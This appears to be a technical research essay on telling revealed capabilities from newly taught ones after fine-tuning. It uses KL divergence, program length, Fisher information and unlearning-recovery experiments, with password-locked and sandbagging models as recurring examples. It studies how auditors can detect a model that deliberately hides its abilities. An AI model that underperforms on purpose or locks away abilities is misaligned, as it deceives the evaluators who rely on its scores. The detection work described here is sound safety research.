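The number of bits a model absorbs can differ greatly from the change in its outputs. The two models above that learned to answer four-option questions both started by guessing and ended by giving the correct letter a probability of 0.70. If the wrong letters always share the remaining probability equally, KL(new‖old) is 0.45 nats per question, or 0.64 bits, for both models. But one absorbed 2.1 bits and the other 274. This KL divergence depends only on the model's outputs before and after training, while EDL also depends on how many examples the training took.

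A password works like a one-bit switch, since it is either in the prompt or not, but it can change every answer by a large amount. For the model locked to write random tokens, the earlier estimate of this change was roughly 2,300 nats per program.

The ideal learner from earlier knows both policies and starts with odds of a million to one against the strong one. However many demonstrations it sees, its total loss can exceed that of a learner who knew the right policy from the start by at most about 20 bits, because its starting weight on the strong policy is one in a million and $\log_2$ of a million is about 20. But its outputs can change by close to 20 bits on every prompt. Over a thousand prompts, at most about 20 bits of learning can therefore produce nearly 20,000 bits of output change.

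Fine-tuning doesn't work like this ideal learner, so EDL can be much larger than the information in the switch. If one working program were enough to remove the random-token lock, EDL would be about 2,300 nats (3,300 bits), the same as the KL divergence for a single answer. The two are equal on average whenever there is only one demonstration and the tuned model matches the demonstrator's distribution. A deep lock can therefore give a high EDL even though the model already had the ability.

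A model can also learn a lot while its average output barely changes. Suppose fine-tuning teaches a model 1,000 unrelated facts worth 10 bits each, and only one prompt in 10,000 is about any of them. The model has to learn about 10,000 bits in total, but if each relevant answer changes by 10 bits, the average output change is only 0.001 bits per prompt.

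## Does a small divergence show that the capability was already there?

A small divergence does not by itself show that the capability was already there, because teaching a model something new can also change its outputs only slightly. But if fine-tuning greatly raises the model's sampled success rate while barely changing its outputs, the model must already have answered correctly fairly often on the same prompts. Bringing out an ability that the model hid completely would take a large change in its outputs.

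### The reweighting argument

A model whose KL(new‖old) stays small can do little more than reweight its existing answers, making some more common and others rarer.

Suppose a fine-tuned model solves 60% of programming problems in sampled attempts, and KL(new‖old) is only 0.5 nats per program. By the lower bound on KL, the old model must have solved at least 16% of them. A model can't write working 200-token programs that often by luck, so the old model already had at least part of the ability.

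The same reasoning fails on a four-option test, because a model without the capability gets 25% by guessing and can reach 60% with a change of 0.27 nats. Even for programs, an experimenter could learn little more from the small divergence than from sampling the old model, since twenty attempts at each problem would have revealed the successes.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, describe reweighting with a simplified mathematical model of reinforcement learning. In it, a language model picks a strategy from a fixed list, such as algebra or exhaustive search, and then carries it out. They prove that, as the weight of the KL penalty shrinks towards zero, training removes some strategies and keeps the rest in their original proportions. For example, if a model uses strategies A, B and C 50%, 30% and 20% of the time, and training favours B and C equally, it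 ends up using B 60% of the time and C 40%. The fixed list rules out new strategies, so the proof can't show whether real training only reweights existing ones.

They also compared the strategies of a real model, Qwen3-14B-Base, before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics. Each version answered each of 240 questions 16 times. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, which is consistent with training reweighting strategies the model already had. But 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that none of the base model's 16 answers to the same question had used. Some of these strategies may not be new, because a strategy that the base model uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 answers.

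### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Zhou and colleagues proposed the broader "superficial alignment hypothesis" in 2023. They claimed that a language model learns almost all of its knowledge and abilities in pre-training, its initial training on large amounts of text, and that later training mainly teaches it which formats to use with people. If this is right, most fine-tuning reveals abilities instead of teaching them.

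The hypothesis is hard to test because "knowledge" and "abilities" are vague. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace them with program length. They define the complexity of a task $T$ at a score $\delta$, written $C(T_\delta)$, as the length in bits of the shortest program that reaches that score. $C(T_\delta\mid\theta)$ is the length of the shortest program that reaches it with free use of a model's weights $\theta$. The information that the model contains about the task is the difference:

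$$I(T_\delta;\theta)=C(T_\delta)-C(T_\delta\mid\theta).$$

The hypothesis is then that many useful tasks need a long program without the model but only a short one with it. Vergara-Browne and colleagues don't set a cut-off for "short", because they see no principled way to choose one.

To find short programs, the researchers tried storing training examples, adapter weights or a prompt inside the program. They compressed the examples and prompts using the model's own predictions, so text the model already predicts well takes few bits. The pretrained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K, a set of math word problems, but a program of 4,358 bits (545 bytes) raised the 32-billion-parameter Olmo3 model to 72.2%. That seems too little information to teach a model much arithmetic, so most of the ability was probably already there.

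Reaching a model's best score can take a far longer program. The GSM8K score of SmolLM3, a three-billion-parameter model, levelled off only when the program reached about 6 gigabytes. After the developers' own later training, called post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits made little difference, but that training had included data for the same tests.

Critics of the hypothesis, including Raghavendra and colleagues, point out that scores often keep rising as fine-tuning data increases. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that a task can be simple at one target score and complex at a higher one. Chen, Perin and others object that training only a model's output layer does not produce good reasoning. The reply is that an ability can be easy to reach by other means even if training that layer alone does not reach it.

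These results support the idea that a short program can reveal an ability, but program length is a different measure from KL divergence. The default password in the 2024 locking experiments has 49 characters, so a program can store it as plain text in 392 bits. With a few more bits of code to add the password to each prompt, the program restores the hidden performance however deep the lock is, while the KL divergence grows with the depth of the lock. Program length therefore describes a password-locked model better than KL does. But someone has to find the short program, and an auditor who doesn't know the password can't write this one. The measured lengths are also only upper limits, and the length a program would need without the model is hard to measure.

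### Does reinforcement learning go beyond the base model?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared open models before and after reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards. They used pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. Pass@1 measures how reliably a model solves problems, and pass@k with a large k measures how many it can solve at all.

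The models trained with reinforcement learning did better than their base models with one attempt per problem, but worse when both had tens or hundreds. On the Minerva mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model scored about nine points higher than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. In another experiment, the share of training problems solved in one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5% during training, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell. Yue and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning made good answers more frequent without adding new ways of reasoning. Fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions did seem to add some, because a model trained this way stayed well ahead of its base model even with many attempts.

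They also measured how probable the trained model's answers were under the base model, using perplexity (the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token). On two competition problems, the perplexities were similar to those of the base model's own more likely answers. This is evidence for reweighting, but it doesn't show that KL was small for whole answers, because the logarithm of the perplexity is only an upper limit on the average KL(new‖old) per token. A perplexity of 1.2 would allow up to 0.18 nats per token, or 182 nats over 1,000 tokens.

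One objection is that pass@k gives credit for a correct final answer even if the reasoning is wrong. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) requires the reasoning to be correct too, and reports that training then helps for every k. Yue and colleagues had checked solutions by hand for 25 of the hardest GSM8K problems each model could solve. They found at least one sound solution for 24 of the base model's problems and 23 of the trained model's. Lucky answers can't explain all of the base models' successes, though the check covered few problems.

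Another objection is that the training was too short. In *Scaling Up RL* (2025), NVIDIA trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 136,000 problems for about 16,000 GPU hours, and pass@1 rose by 14.7% on mathematics and 54.8% on logic puzzles. NVIDIA used a small KL penalty but periodically replaced the reference model with a recent version of the model in training, because a penalty against a fixed reference can discourage useful changes. A model trained this way can stay close to each reference and still end up far from the original model.

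Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, tested models from this series question by question, with up to 8,192 attempts on each. Out of about 3,400 questions, one model solved 48 that its base model never solved, but failed on 175 that the base model had solved. On a hard graph-colouring task, training raised the one-attempt score from 12% to 96%, yet both models solved every problem when given 2,048 attempts. On a few other puzzles, the trained model was still ahead at the largest number of attempts tested. Cheng and colleagues also found a gain on one of these, BoxNet, where pass@1024 rose from 34% to 51%. So longer training sometimes lets a model solve new problems, but in the tests by Wu and colleagues, the trained models lost the ability to solve more problems than they gained.

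In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) use a teacher's solutions to help reinforcement learning with problems that a model always fails. In each of three rounds, they pick 20 problems that the model solves rarely or not at all, fine-tune it on worked solutions to them, and then continue with reinforcement learning. Average pass@256 rose by 9.8 points over the base models, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. These scores don't show whether the few dozen solutions taught the models new methods or made rare existing methods common enough for rewards to reinforce.

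### What counts as "already there"

Wu and colleagues point out that a language model gives every possible finite answer some probability. "Already there" therefore has to mean more than a probability above zero. Yue and colleagues concede that even random typing would eventually produce a correct solution. A yes-or-no answer requires choosing a number of attempts, and a small output change can move a problem across that cut-off.

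Suppose a model's success rate on a problem rises from 0.01% to 1%. This change can take as little as 0.036 nats of KL(new‖old), but it raises the chance of at least one success in 256 attempts (pass@256) from 2.5% to 92%. By that measure, the model has gained an ability with very little divergence. If the success rate then falls from 1% to zero, pass@256 also falls to zero, and this change can take as little as 0.01 nats.

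This may explain why, in experiments by Yue and colleagues, adding a KL penalty left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower, even though the penalty was meant to keep the model close to the base model. *ARMOR* (2026) notes that the usual penalty, KL(new‖old), discourages answers that are unlikely under the reference model but doesn't discourage losing valid answers that the reference model covered. A small KL in this direction therefore does not even show that the old abilities are intact.

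Making a problem reliably solvable takes a larger divergence. If a base model fails a problem 8,192 times in a row, its success rate is probably below 0.037%, and raising that to 50% would take at least 3.3 nats on that problem. The reweighting argument is sound for such changes if the experimenter measures KL on the same problems. But it only covers answers that the old model visibly gives, and a lock is meant to prevent the model from giving good ones.

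### Two models with the same visible outputs

Suppose two models give identical output distributions on ordinary prompts. One is password-locked and does the task well when the password is present. The other does it badly with or without the password. If both are then trained until they do the task well on ordinary prompts, again with identical output distributions, the training reveals an existing ability in the locked model and creates a new one in the other.

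If $p$ is the output distribution that both models start with and $q$ is the one they both end with, then

$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{new}\,\|\,\text{old})_{\text{locked}}=\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\mathrm{KL}(\text{new}\,\|\,\text{old})_{\text{ignorant}}.$$

The same holds for KL(old‖new), the rise in score and any other quantity calculated only from $p$ and $q$. None of them can show which model had the ability.

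The artificial task that Greenblatt and colleagues used, in which the weak policy ignores 16 of the 32 functions, comes close to providing such a pair. An experimenter could train one small transformer to give weak answers to ordinary prompts and strong answers after the password, and train an initially identical copy on weak answers only. The second model's training data would not show what those 16 functions do. If both models imitated the weak policy perfectly, their outputs on ordinary prompts would match. To give strong answers to those prompts, the second model would have to learn the 16 functions, while the first would mainly have to learn to use them without the password. The first would probably need fewer examples and absorb fewer bits from them, even though both models' outputs would change by the same amount.

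Real models would match only approximately, so their divergences would differ for reasons such as leftover differences in style. A more serious objection is that revealing a capability and teaching one might change outputs by different amounts in practice, even if they don't have to. For example, teaching often takes many demonstrations from another author, which also change the model's style. The argument from matched models doesn't rule out such a correlation. But if the demonstrations cause it, an experimenter could remove it by unlocking one model with demonstrations in an unfamiliar style and teaching the other with demonstrations in its own style.

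The reweighting argument can't distinguish the two models either. If a 16% success rate on programs shows that the locked model has part of the ability, it shows the same for the ignorant model. The locked model differs in what it can do with the password, and neither $p$ nor $q$ describes that.

### Counterexamples in both directions

Even without matched models, the size of the output change doesn't reliably show whether the capability was already there. The figures below are theoretical minimums or rough estimates, not measurements.

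| Training | Did the model have the ability before? | KL(new‖old) on ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Unlocks a model that was guessing on four-option questions, to 60% | Yes | At least 0.27 nats per question |
| Teaches an ignorant model enough history to go from guessing to 60% | No | At least 0.27 nats per question |
| Unlocks a model that answered almost everything wrongly, from 2% to 60% | Yes | At least 1.68 nats per question |
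| Unlocks a model that wrote random tokens instead of programs | Yes | Roughly 2,300 nats per program |
| Teaches facts that matter to one prompt in 10,000 | No | 0.0007 nats per prompt, on average |
| Teaches a skill that the model uses only after a password | No | Close to zero |

Revealing an ability can take a large change because KL is high when the old model gave the new answers low probability, whatever the reason. The last row of the table shows the opposite case, where a model gains an ability with little measured change. A model that lacks the skill is trained on the usual locking data, with weak answers to ordinary prompts and strong answers after the password. If this succeeds, the model learns the whole skill, but its answers to ordinary prompts hardly change. Someone comparing the two versions only on ordinary prompts would see a divergence near zero and could easily conclude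 that the model had learned nothing.

In the history example, the output distribution changes only slightly, even without rare prompts or hidden triggers. A model may have to learn hundreds of separate facts to get from 25% to 60% accuracy, but the change is small because each answer is a single letter and the old model already guessed the right one a quarter of the time.

### Would other prompts or the training path help?

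An experimenter could measure the change on a wider range of prompts. This would solve the problem of rare facts, since measuring KL only on questions about those facts would reveal the full change. Including the password in the prompts would also distinguish the locked model from the ignorant one, but the locked model's answers to those prompts would already show that it had the ability, so the experimenter would not need to measure a divergence.

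Without the password, the problem remains, because the two models could match on every other subject the experimenter tests, both before and after training. Training on one subject might well affect other subjects differently in a real locked model than in a real ignorant one, but that would be evidence about how the change spreads, not about whether it is small.

A definition of capability that counted performance on every possible prompt would be too broad, because some prompts supply the ability themselves. Sharma (2025), in *Eliciting Fine-Tuned Transformer Capabilities via Inference-Time Techniques*, argues that a base model with the whole fine-tuning dataset in its prompt can match the fine-tuned model's outputs as closely as we like. The argument requires unlimited context and computing power, and it assumes that the model learns well from examples in its prompt, which is much of what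 needs proving. Still, it illustrates the problem that a model ignorant of a task may perform well if the prompt contains a complete course in it. The definition therefore has to exclude such prompts, as Greenblatt and colleagues do by allowing only "reasonable" ones.

Another option is to measure the Fisher length of the path a model takes during training, which would reveal detours. A locked model might move directly to good answers, while one that lacks the capability might first pass through several kinds of wrong answer.

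In principle, the locked model and the ignorant model can even follow the same route. Suppose an experimenter saves 100 checkpoints while unlocking the locked model, then trains the ignorant model to copy each checkpoint's outputs in turn on a set of prompts. If the copying is accurate, both models pass through the same output distributions in the same order, so their path lengths on those prompts will agree, although one model is learning the task and the other already knew it. In ordinary training the routes could differ, but the learning rate, the demonstrations and the order of the data would also affect them, so a longer path would not by itself show that the model had learned something new.

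### Does Fisher information solve the problem?

The Fisher–Rao distance depends only on the two output distributions being compared, so, like KL, it can't show whether the capability was already there. If the locked and ignorant models both go from 25% to 60% correct, and only the success rate changes, the distance is 0.72 for both.

The Fisher matrix contains more information than the outputs alone because it describes how the outputs respond to changes in the weights. Two models can give identical answers and still respond very differently when training changes their weights. A locked model can already compute good answers, so a small change to the part that checks for the password might be enough to make it give them. A model without the capability would have to learn to compute those answers, which might take a larger change to its weights for the same change in outputs.

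As a toy example, suppose the log-odds of a correct answer are $aw+b$, where $w$ is the only weight that training changes and $a$ sets how strongly $w$ affects the output. Let $a$ be 100 in the locked model and 1 in the ignorant one. Raising the probability of a correct answer from 2% to 60% requires the log-odds to rise by 4.30 in both models.

| | Locked model | Ignorant model |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the weight | 0.043 | 4.30 |
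| Fisher length of the change | 1.49 | 1.49 |
| Fisher length per unit of weight change | 34.6 | 0.346 |

The Fisher length is the same for both models because their outputs change in the same way, but the weight change is 100 times smaller in the locked model. So a large Fisher length for a small weight change, rather than a small output change, may be a sign of a revealed ability.

This is only a hypothesis, and no published work seems to have tested it on a locked model and a matching model that lacks the capability. The earlier experiments with random noise in the weights offer some support, since noise alone largely unlocked one model prompted to sandbag. But it did little for another, and neither experiment included a model without the capability for comparison.

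The hypothesis could also fail for several reasons. Circuit-broken locks and locks trained in from the start may need large weight changes even though the model has the ability. A benign model that loses marks because of its answer format might improve after a tiny weight change, so a high ratio would not prove deliberate sandbagging. The ratio also depends on how a network is parameterized, so a fair comparison needs two models with the same architecture, parameterization and trainable parameters.

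Measuring Fisher information only at the start of training could also be misleading. In the toy example, the Fisher information for the weight is $a^2\theta(1-\theta)$, where $\theta$ is the success rate. If a deep lock holds the success rate at 0.01%, this is about 1, compared with 2,500 at 50%, so the weight that controls the lock would look unimportant when the lock was strongest. An experimenter would have to add up the Fisher lengths throughout training and divide the total by the distance the weights had moved. If that ratio were no higher for locked models than for matched ignorant ones over several training runs, the hypothesis would be wrong for that kind of lock.

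## Which tests separate revealing a capability from teaching it?

In the clearest test, researchers train a model on some facts and then test it on others that it couldn't have learned from the training data. If its score rises much more than that of a model that never learned those facts, it must already have known many of them. This works less well for skills, because practice on one programming problem can help with the next. For a skill, researchers can compare how quickly the model suspected of hiding it improves with how quickly a model that never had it does. In both tests, a model that fails to improve may still have the ability.

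Most of the evidence comes from machine unlearning, the attempt to remove knowledge from a trained model. When an unlearned model answers badly, researchers have to find out whether the knowledge is gone or only hard to reach, as they do with a model they suspect is locked.

### Testing on facts left out of the training

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, start from a strict definition of removal. Their example is the question of whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. If unlearning has removed the answer, the model's final weights should not depend on which year is correct. Let $Y$ be the correct answer, $\theta$ the weights before unlearning and $U$ the unlearning procedure. Removal is complete if the mutual information between the final weights and the answer is zero:

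$$I(U(\theta);Y)=0.$$

Nobody can calculate this for a large model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it by retraining. They collect independent facts, so that knowing some doesn't help a model guess the others. They apply unlearning to all of the facts, split them at random into a training set and a test set, and fine-tune the unlearned model on the training set. This may undo whatever keeps the model from giving its answers, but because the facts are independent, even training on hundreds of them can't teach the model the test facts.

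Deeb and Roger's main experiments used Llama 3 8B, with 628 facts for training and 157 for testing. The model had learned most of the facts in its original training, including the dates of twentieth-century events and answers to MMLU and WMDP questions. For one other set, they invented names and birth years and taught them to the model by fine-tuning.

They tried three unlearning methods. Gradient difference makes the facts less probable while keeping other text probable. RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) disturbs the model's internal activity when the facts come up. The remaining method trains the model on wrong answers. They measured the result with a recovery rate:

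$$\text{recovery rate}=\frac{\text{test score of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{test score of the original model after the same retraining}}.$$

For facts from the original training, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method, as long as unlearning had left the model's other knowledge nearly intact. Most of this supposedly removed knowledge was therefore still in the weights. For the invented birthdays, the recovery rate was high after RMU but below 35% after the other two methods.

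This ratio counts lucky guesses as recovery. If the original model scores 80% on four-option questions, a model that only guesses has a recovery rate of 31%. A rate below 35% could therefore mean that almost nothing survived. Deeb and Roger also retrained a model that had never seen the birthdays, and its accuracy reached at most 31.2%. So the training facts provided little information about the test answers, and the small excess over the 25% expected from guessing may come from picking the best of several learning rates and stopping points.

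A small flaw in the data can change the result of a retraining test. In an early version of the birthday set, a few names appeared twice with different birth years, and retraining seemed to recover the unlearned information. After a reviewer asked about duplicates, Deeb and Roger replaced the repeated names, and most of the recovery disappeared for models unlearned with gradient difference or by training on wrong answers.

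Another of their experiments more closely resembles a lock. They taught the model birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then trained only the second half to suppress some of those birthdays and keep the rest. The knowledge had to be intact, since the suppression training didn't change the layers that stored it. The model then scored 35% on the suppressed birthdays and 82% on the others. Retraining on some of the suppressed birthdays quickly raised the score on the other suppressed ones to 83%, even though the model had learned to suppress particular people's birthdays and not birthdays in general.

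### What later studies changed

Later studies have kept the retraining test but often report recovery differently. *Beyond Superficial Forgetting* (2025) subtracts the score before retraining from the score after it. That difference depends on the starting score. A model that rises from 30% to 60% gains twice as much as one that rises from 60% to 75%, but its final score is lower. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) raises this problem and compares models with nearly the same score before retraining. In that comparison, its proposed unlearning method still lowered the score on held-out facts after retraining.

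*Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) also reports mixed results for retraining. One unlearned model's score on the forgotten material rose from 15% to 58% after training on other data. But on one topic, where an unlearned model started at 0 out of 20, training on a subset of the facts recovered little beyond that subset. Newer unlearning methods may remove more knowledge than the 2024 ones did, or they may hide it in a way that this training doesn't undo, and the held-out score would be low in either case.

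### When the training gives the answers away

If the training data can't contain the answers, a large gain in score suggests that the model already knew them. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by Łucki and others on a model that scored 29.9% on WMDP's biology questions after unlearning with RMU. Fine-tuning on just five examples of material that the model was meant to keep raised its score to 62.4%, close to the 64.4% it scored before unlearning. Those five examples could hardly have taught it the answers to more than a thousand biology questions.

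However, test questions are hard to keep fully independent of training questions. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a small model, on 100, 200 or 500 multiple-choice questions from TOFU, a benchmark about fictitious authors. Phi-1.5 was released before TOFU, so it could not have learned about these authors beforehand, yet its accuracy on other TOFU questions rose significantly. The questions may share patterns that make the right option easier to spot. The set also has ten questions per author, so some of the gain could come from related questions if the training and test sets shared authors.

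Multiple-choice tests make it especially easy to mistake a newly learned test-taking habit for recovered knowledge. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always choosing the longest option scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions, a habit a model could learn from a few demonstrations. Because of such shortcuts, they dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a version that scores each answer separately, without showing the model the alternatives.

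The same training can lead to opposite conclusions depending on the answer format. In some of Feng and colleagues' tests, fine-tuned models regained their original accuracy when scored on the letter they chose, but not when scored on the probability they gave the answer's full text. Regaining accuracy only on letter choices is therefore weak evidence that a model had the knowledge before fine-tuning.

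A prompt can also give a model answers it didn't have. Feng and colleagues estimate that an optimised prompt of 100 tokens holds about 1,500 bits, roughly the amount they calculate is needed to store correct answers to 55% of the biology questions. To test this, they trained a small Llama model on the test answers and used it to optimise a prompt. Adding that prompt raised the score of the original model, which had not been trained on the answers, from 39.9% to 53.8%. The prompt may have supplied answers, or it may have helped the model use what it already knew. A prompt optimised on a model without the answers would be a useful control. Feng and colleagues recommend that evaluators state how much information a test allows into the model.

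### Comparing relearning speeds

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, compared models that had an ability with models that never had it. In the language experiment, a 100-million-parameter model was trained on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, while the control was trained only on the English. In the arithmetic experiment, a 300-million-parameter model learned all four operations, while the control learned only addition and subtraction, with extra English text in place of multiplication and division.

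They then trained the fully taught model to copy the control's output distributions on both the material it should keep and the material it should lose, until the KL divergence was close to zero. They trained a randomly initialized network to copy the control in the same way. Finally, they trained all three models for 500 steps on Korean, or on multiplication and division, at ten learning rates.

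| Model | Had learned the ability before? | Relearning |
|---|---|---|
| Fully taught model, trained to copy the control | Yes | Fast |
| Random network, trained to copy the control | No | Slow, close to the control |
| Control | No | Slow |

Before relearning, all three models had nearly the same output distributions, so an experimenter could not have identified the one with the hidden ability by measuring divergence then, as expected from the matched-pair argument. The difference appeared only when further training began.

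The two copies make the best comparison because they had the same teacher and the same copying data. The English-only control had seen half as many tokens as the fully taught model, so its slower learning could partly reflect less training overall. Even the copies differ in more than the hidden ability, since one started from a trained network and the other from random weights. If trained networks learn any new material faster, that speed would look like hidden knowledge in this test. An experimenter could check by teaching both copies something neither had seen, such as a third language.

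Lee and colleagues also suppressed the ability with ordinary unlearning methods, then trained a randomly initialized network to copy the suppressed model, a process called distillation. The distilled networks relearned much more slowly than the suppressed models, and in some cases almost as slowly as the control. The exception was arithmetic after RMU, where distillation helped less. That suppressed model still got 6.8% of multiplications and divisions right, compared with 1.3% for the best method, so the distilled network may have learned some of the ability from it.

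### Models pretrained on filtered data

O'Brien and colleagues built much larger controls by pretraining 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens, after removing documents that might teach a model about biological threats. They compared these models with one trained on unfiltered data, and with versions of that model in which circuit-breaking suppressed the knowledge.

Fine-tuning on WikiText, a collection of general encyclopedia articles, quickly undid the circuit-breaking but did not change the filtered models' knowledge of biological threats. General articles are unlikely to supply the specialised answers, so the circuit-broken models must have kept them. This applies the held-out test with training data from a different subject.

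The researchers also fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of scientific text about biological threats, which could teach the missing knowledge. The filtered models resisted this for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as the models with safeguards added after pretraining. If one model recovers after a few hundred steps and a filtered model has barely improved after thousands, the first model very probably had the knowledge already.

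Filtering removes more than the target knowledge, though. The strongest filter discarded 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of pretraining because they contained certain terms, and many of those documents must have covered harmless biology. The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on general tests, but they could still be slower to learn biology for reasons unrelated to the dangerous facts.

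Changing the filtered models' internal activity directly, with adjustments optimised on 32 questions, raised their multiple-choice scores surprisingly far. The adjustments didn't work when the models had to judge each answer without seeing the others. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the adjustments taught the models a general trick for multiple-choice questions. Without the second format, the models would have seemed to recover knowledge they had never had.

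### Skills and partial knowledge

Deeb and Roger acknowledge that their test, which relies on independent items, can't easily cover a skill such as coding, because any two programming problems draw on the same knowledge. *Technical Manual for Toolkit for Confidence-Corpus Consistency, Corpus Absorption and Rule Learning* (2026) describes an arithmetic version that trains a model on the correct answers to 57 additions and then tests it on 24 others. If the model gets only the 57 right, it has memorised them. If it also gets the 24 right, it can add again, but the 57 examples might be enough to teach addition to a model that had never learned it, so the experimenter still needs a control model that was never taught to add.

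Training a model on a skill distant from the hidden one helps separate revealing a capability from teaching it. In the 2024 password experiments, for example, demonstrations in C++ unlocked mathematics. Training on a more distant skill can teach less of the hidden one, but it is also less likely to open a narrow lock.

Partial knowledge is a deeper problem, because a model may have some of what a task requires and need to learn the rest. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models could not recall facts about biological threats, but they answered well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer, so they could already understand biology texts. Such a model might learn the missing facts faster than one that couldn't follow the text, even though it knew none of them beforehand.

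Lee and colleagues produced intermediate cases by damaging a suppressed model's weights before distillation. They replaced the weights $\theta$ with

$$(1-\alpha)\,\theta+\alpha\beta N,$$

where $N$ is random noise, $\beta$ sets its scale and $\alpha$ determines how much of the original remains. They then trained the damaged network to copy the suppressed model. Replacing a fifth of the weights' values in this way ($\alpha=0.2$) noticeably slowed the relearning of Korean. Arithmetic needed an $\alpha$ of about 0.55, and larger values slowed relearning further in both cases. Relearning speed therefore varies by degrees, with no obvious point at which hidden knowledge ends and absent knowledge begins.

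Limited-parameter fine-tuning also compares how quickly a model learns a behaviour with how quickly a control does. Kane and colleagues found that models without the hidden behaviour learned it more slowly, which is again a difference of degree.

### When a model fails to improve

A model may fail to recover a capability because the training was unsuitable. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) reports relearning tests in which a basic training algorithm recovered nothing from any unlearned model, while another algorithm damaged all of them. Training on the forgotten examples recovered far more than training on indirect substitutes. Held-out tests have to use substitutes, which avoids teaching the answers but makes the tests worse at unlocking capabilities.

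A damaged model can also appear to lack a capability. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) tested versions of Llama-3.1-8B after unlearning and retrained them on the lost material. Two versions regained 27 and 30 percentage points. Others recovered little because unlearning had severely damaged their general performance. If a model fails to relearn, an evaluator should therefore check whether it can still do ordinary tasks and learn something new.

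Training may also miss a hidden capability because the lock is too narrow. Deeb and Roger expect their test to miss facts that a model hides separately, in different parts of the network. Similarly, when Taylor and colleagues tested Oak, its security skills stayed locked after training on other tasks.

### Eight demonstrations and 100 questions

Suppose a model can answer questions about the founding dates of obscure societies, but a lock suppresses its correct answers. An auditor suspects this and compares it with a similar model that is known to lack the information because its developer removed every mention of these societies from its training data. Both models answer about 25 of 100 four-option questions correctly. The auditor fine-tunes each model on correct answers about eight other societies, then retests it on the same 100 questions. The scores below are invented.

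| Locked model | Ignorant model | What the auditor can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 65 | 26 | The suspected model already knew about half the answers |
| 65 | 45 | It probably knew some of them, but part of the gain has another cause |
| 65 | 63 | Undecided: the training or the questions may have given the answers away |
| 35 | 26 | Undecided: the difference could be chance |
| 27 | 26 | Undecided: the model may be ignorant, or the lock may have held |

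In the first case, eight dates can't have supplied dozens of others, and the ignorant model shows that the questions didn't reveal them. If the suspected model has learned some of the answers and guesses the rest, a score of 65 means it has learned about 53% of them. The auditor still can't accuse it of sandbagging, because benign models can improve this way too.

If the ignorant model scores 45, it has learned to exploit something in the test. The suspected model still scores 20 points higher, and that gap is almost three times its standard error of 6.9, so it is unlikely to be chance. If the ignorant model scores 63, the auditor can't learn anything useful about the suspected model from the result and needs better questions.

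A gap of nine points has a standard error of about 6.5 points, so it could be due to chance. With 1,000 questions, the standard error would fall to about 2 points, and the same gap would be clear evidence of some earlier knowledge.

If neither model improves, the auditor can repeat the test with other sets of eight demonstrations. Earlier experiments with four answer letters suggest that a run may unlock a model almost completely or hardly at all, so one failure is weak evidence that the model doesn't know the dates. After ten failures, a success rate above about one in four per run would be unlikely. The auditor could also train on several hundred founding dates without revealing the 100 in the test. If that failed too, it would be more plausible that the model doesn't know the dates, but a lock that hides each date separately would give the same result.

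Now suppose the 100 items are programming problems and the demonstrations are eight working programs. The locked model's score rises from 3 to 45, and the ignorant model's from 3 to 6. Eight programs are evidently not enough to teach a similar model to program, so the locked model must already have had some relevant ability. The scores don't show whether it had the whole skill or only most of the parts and learned the rest from the eight programs.
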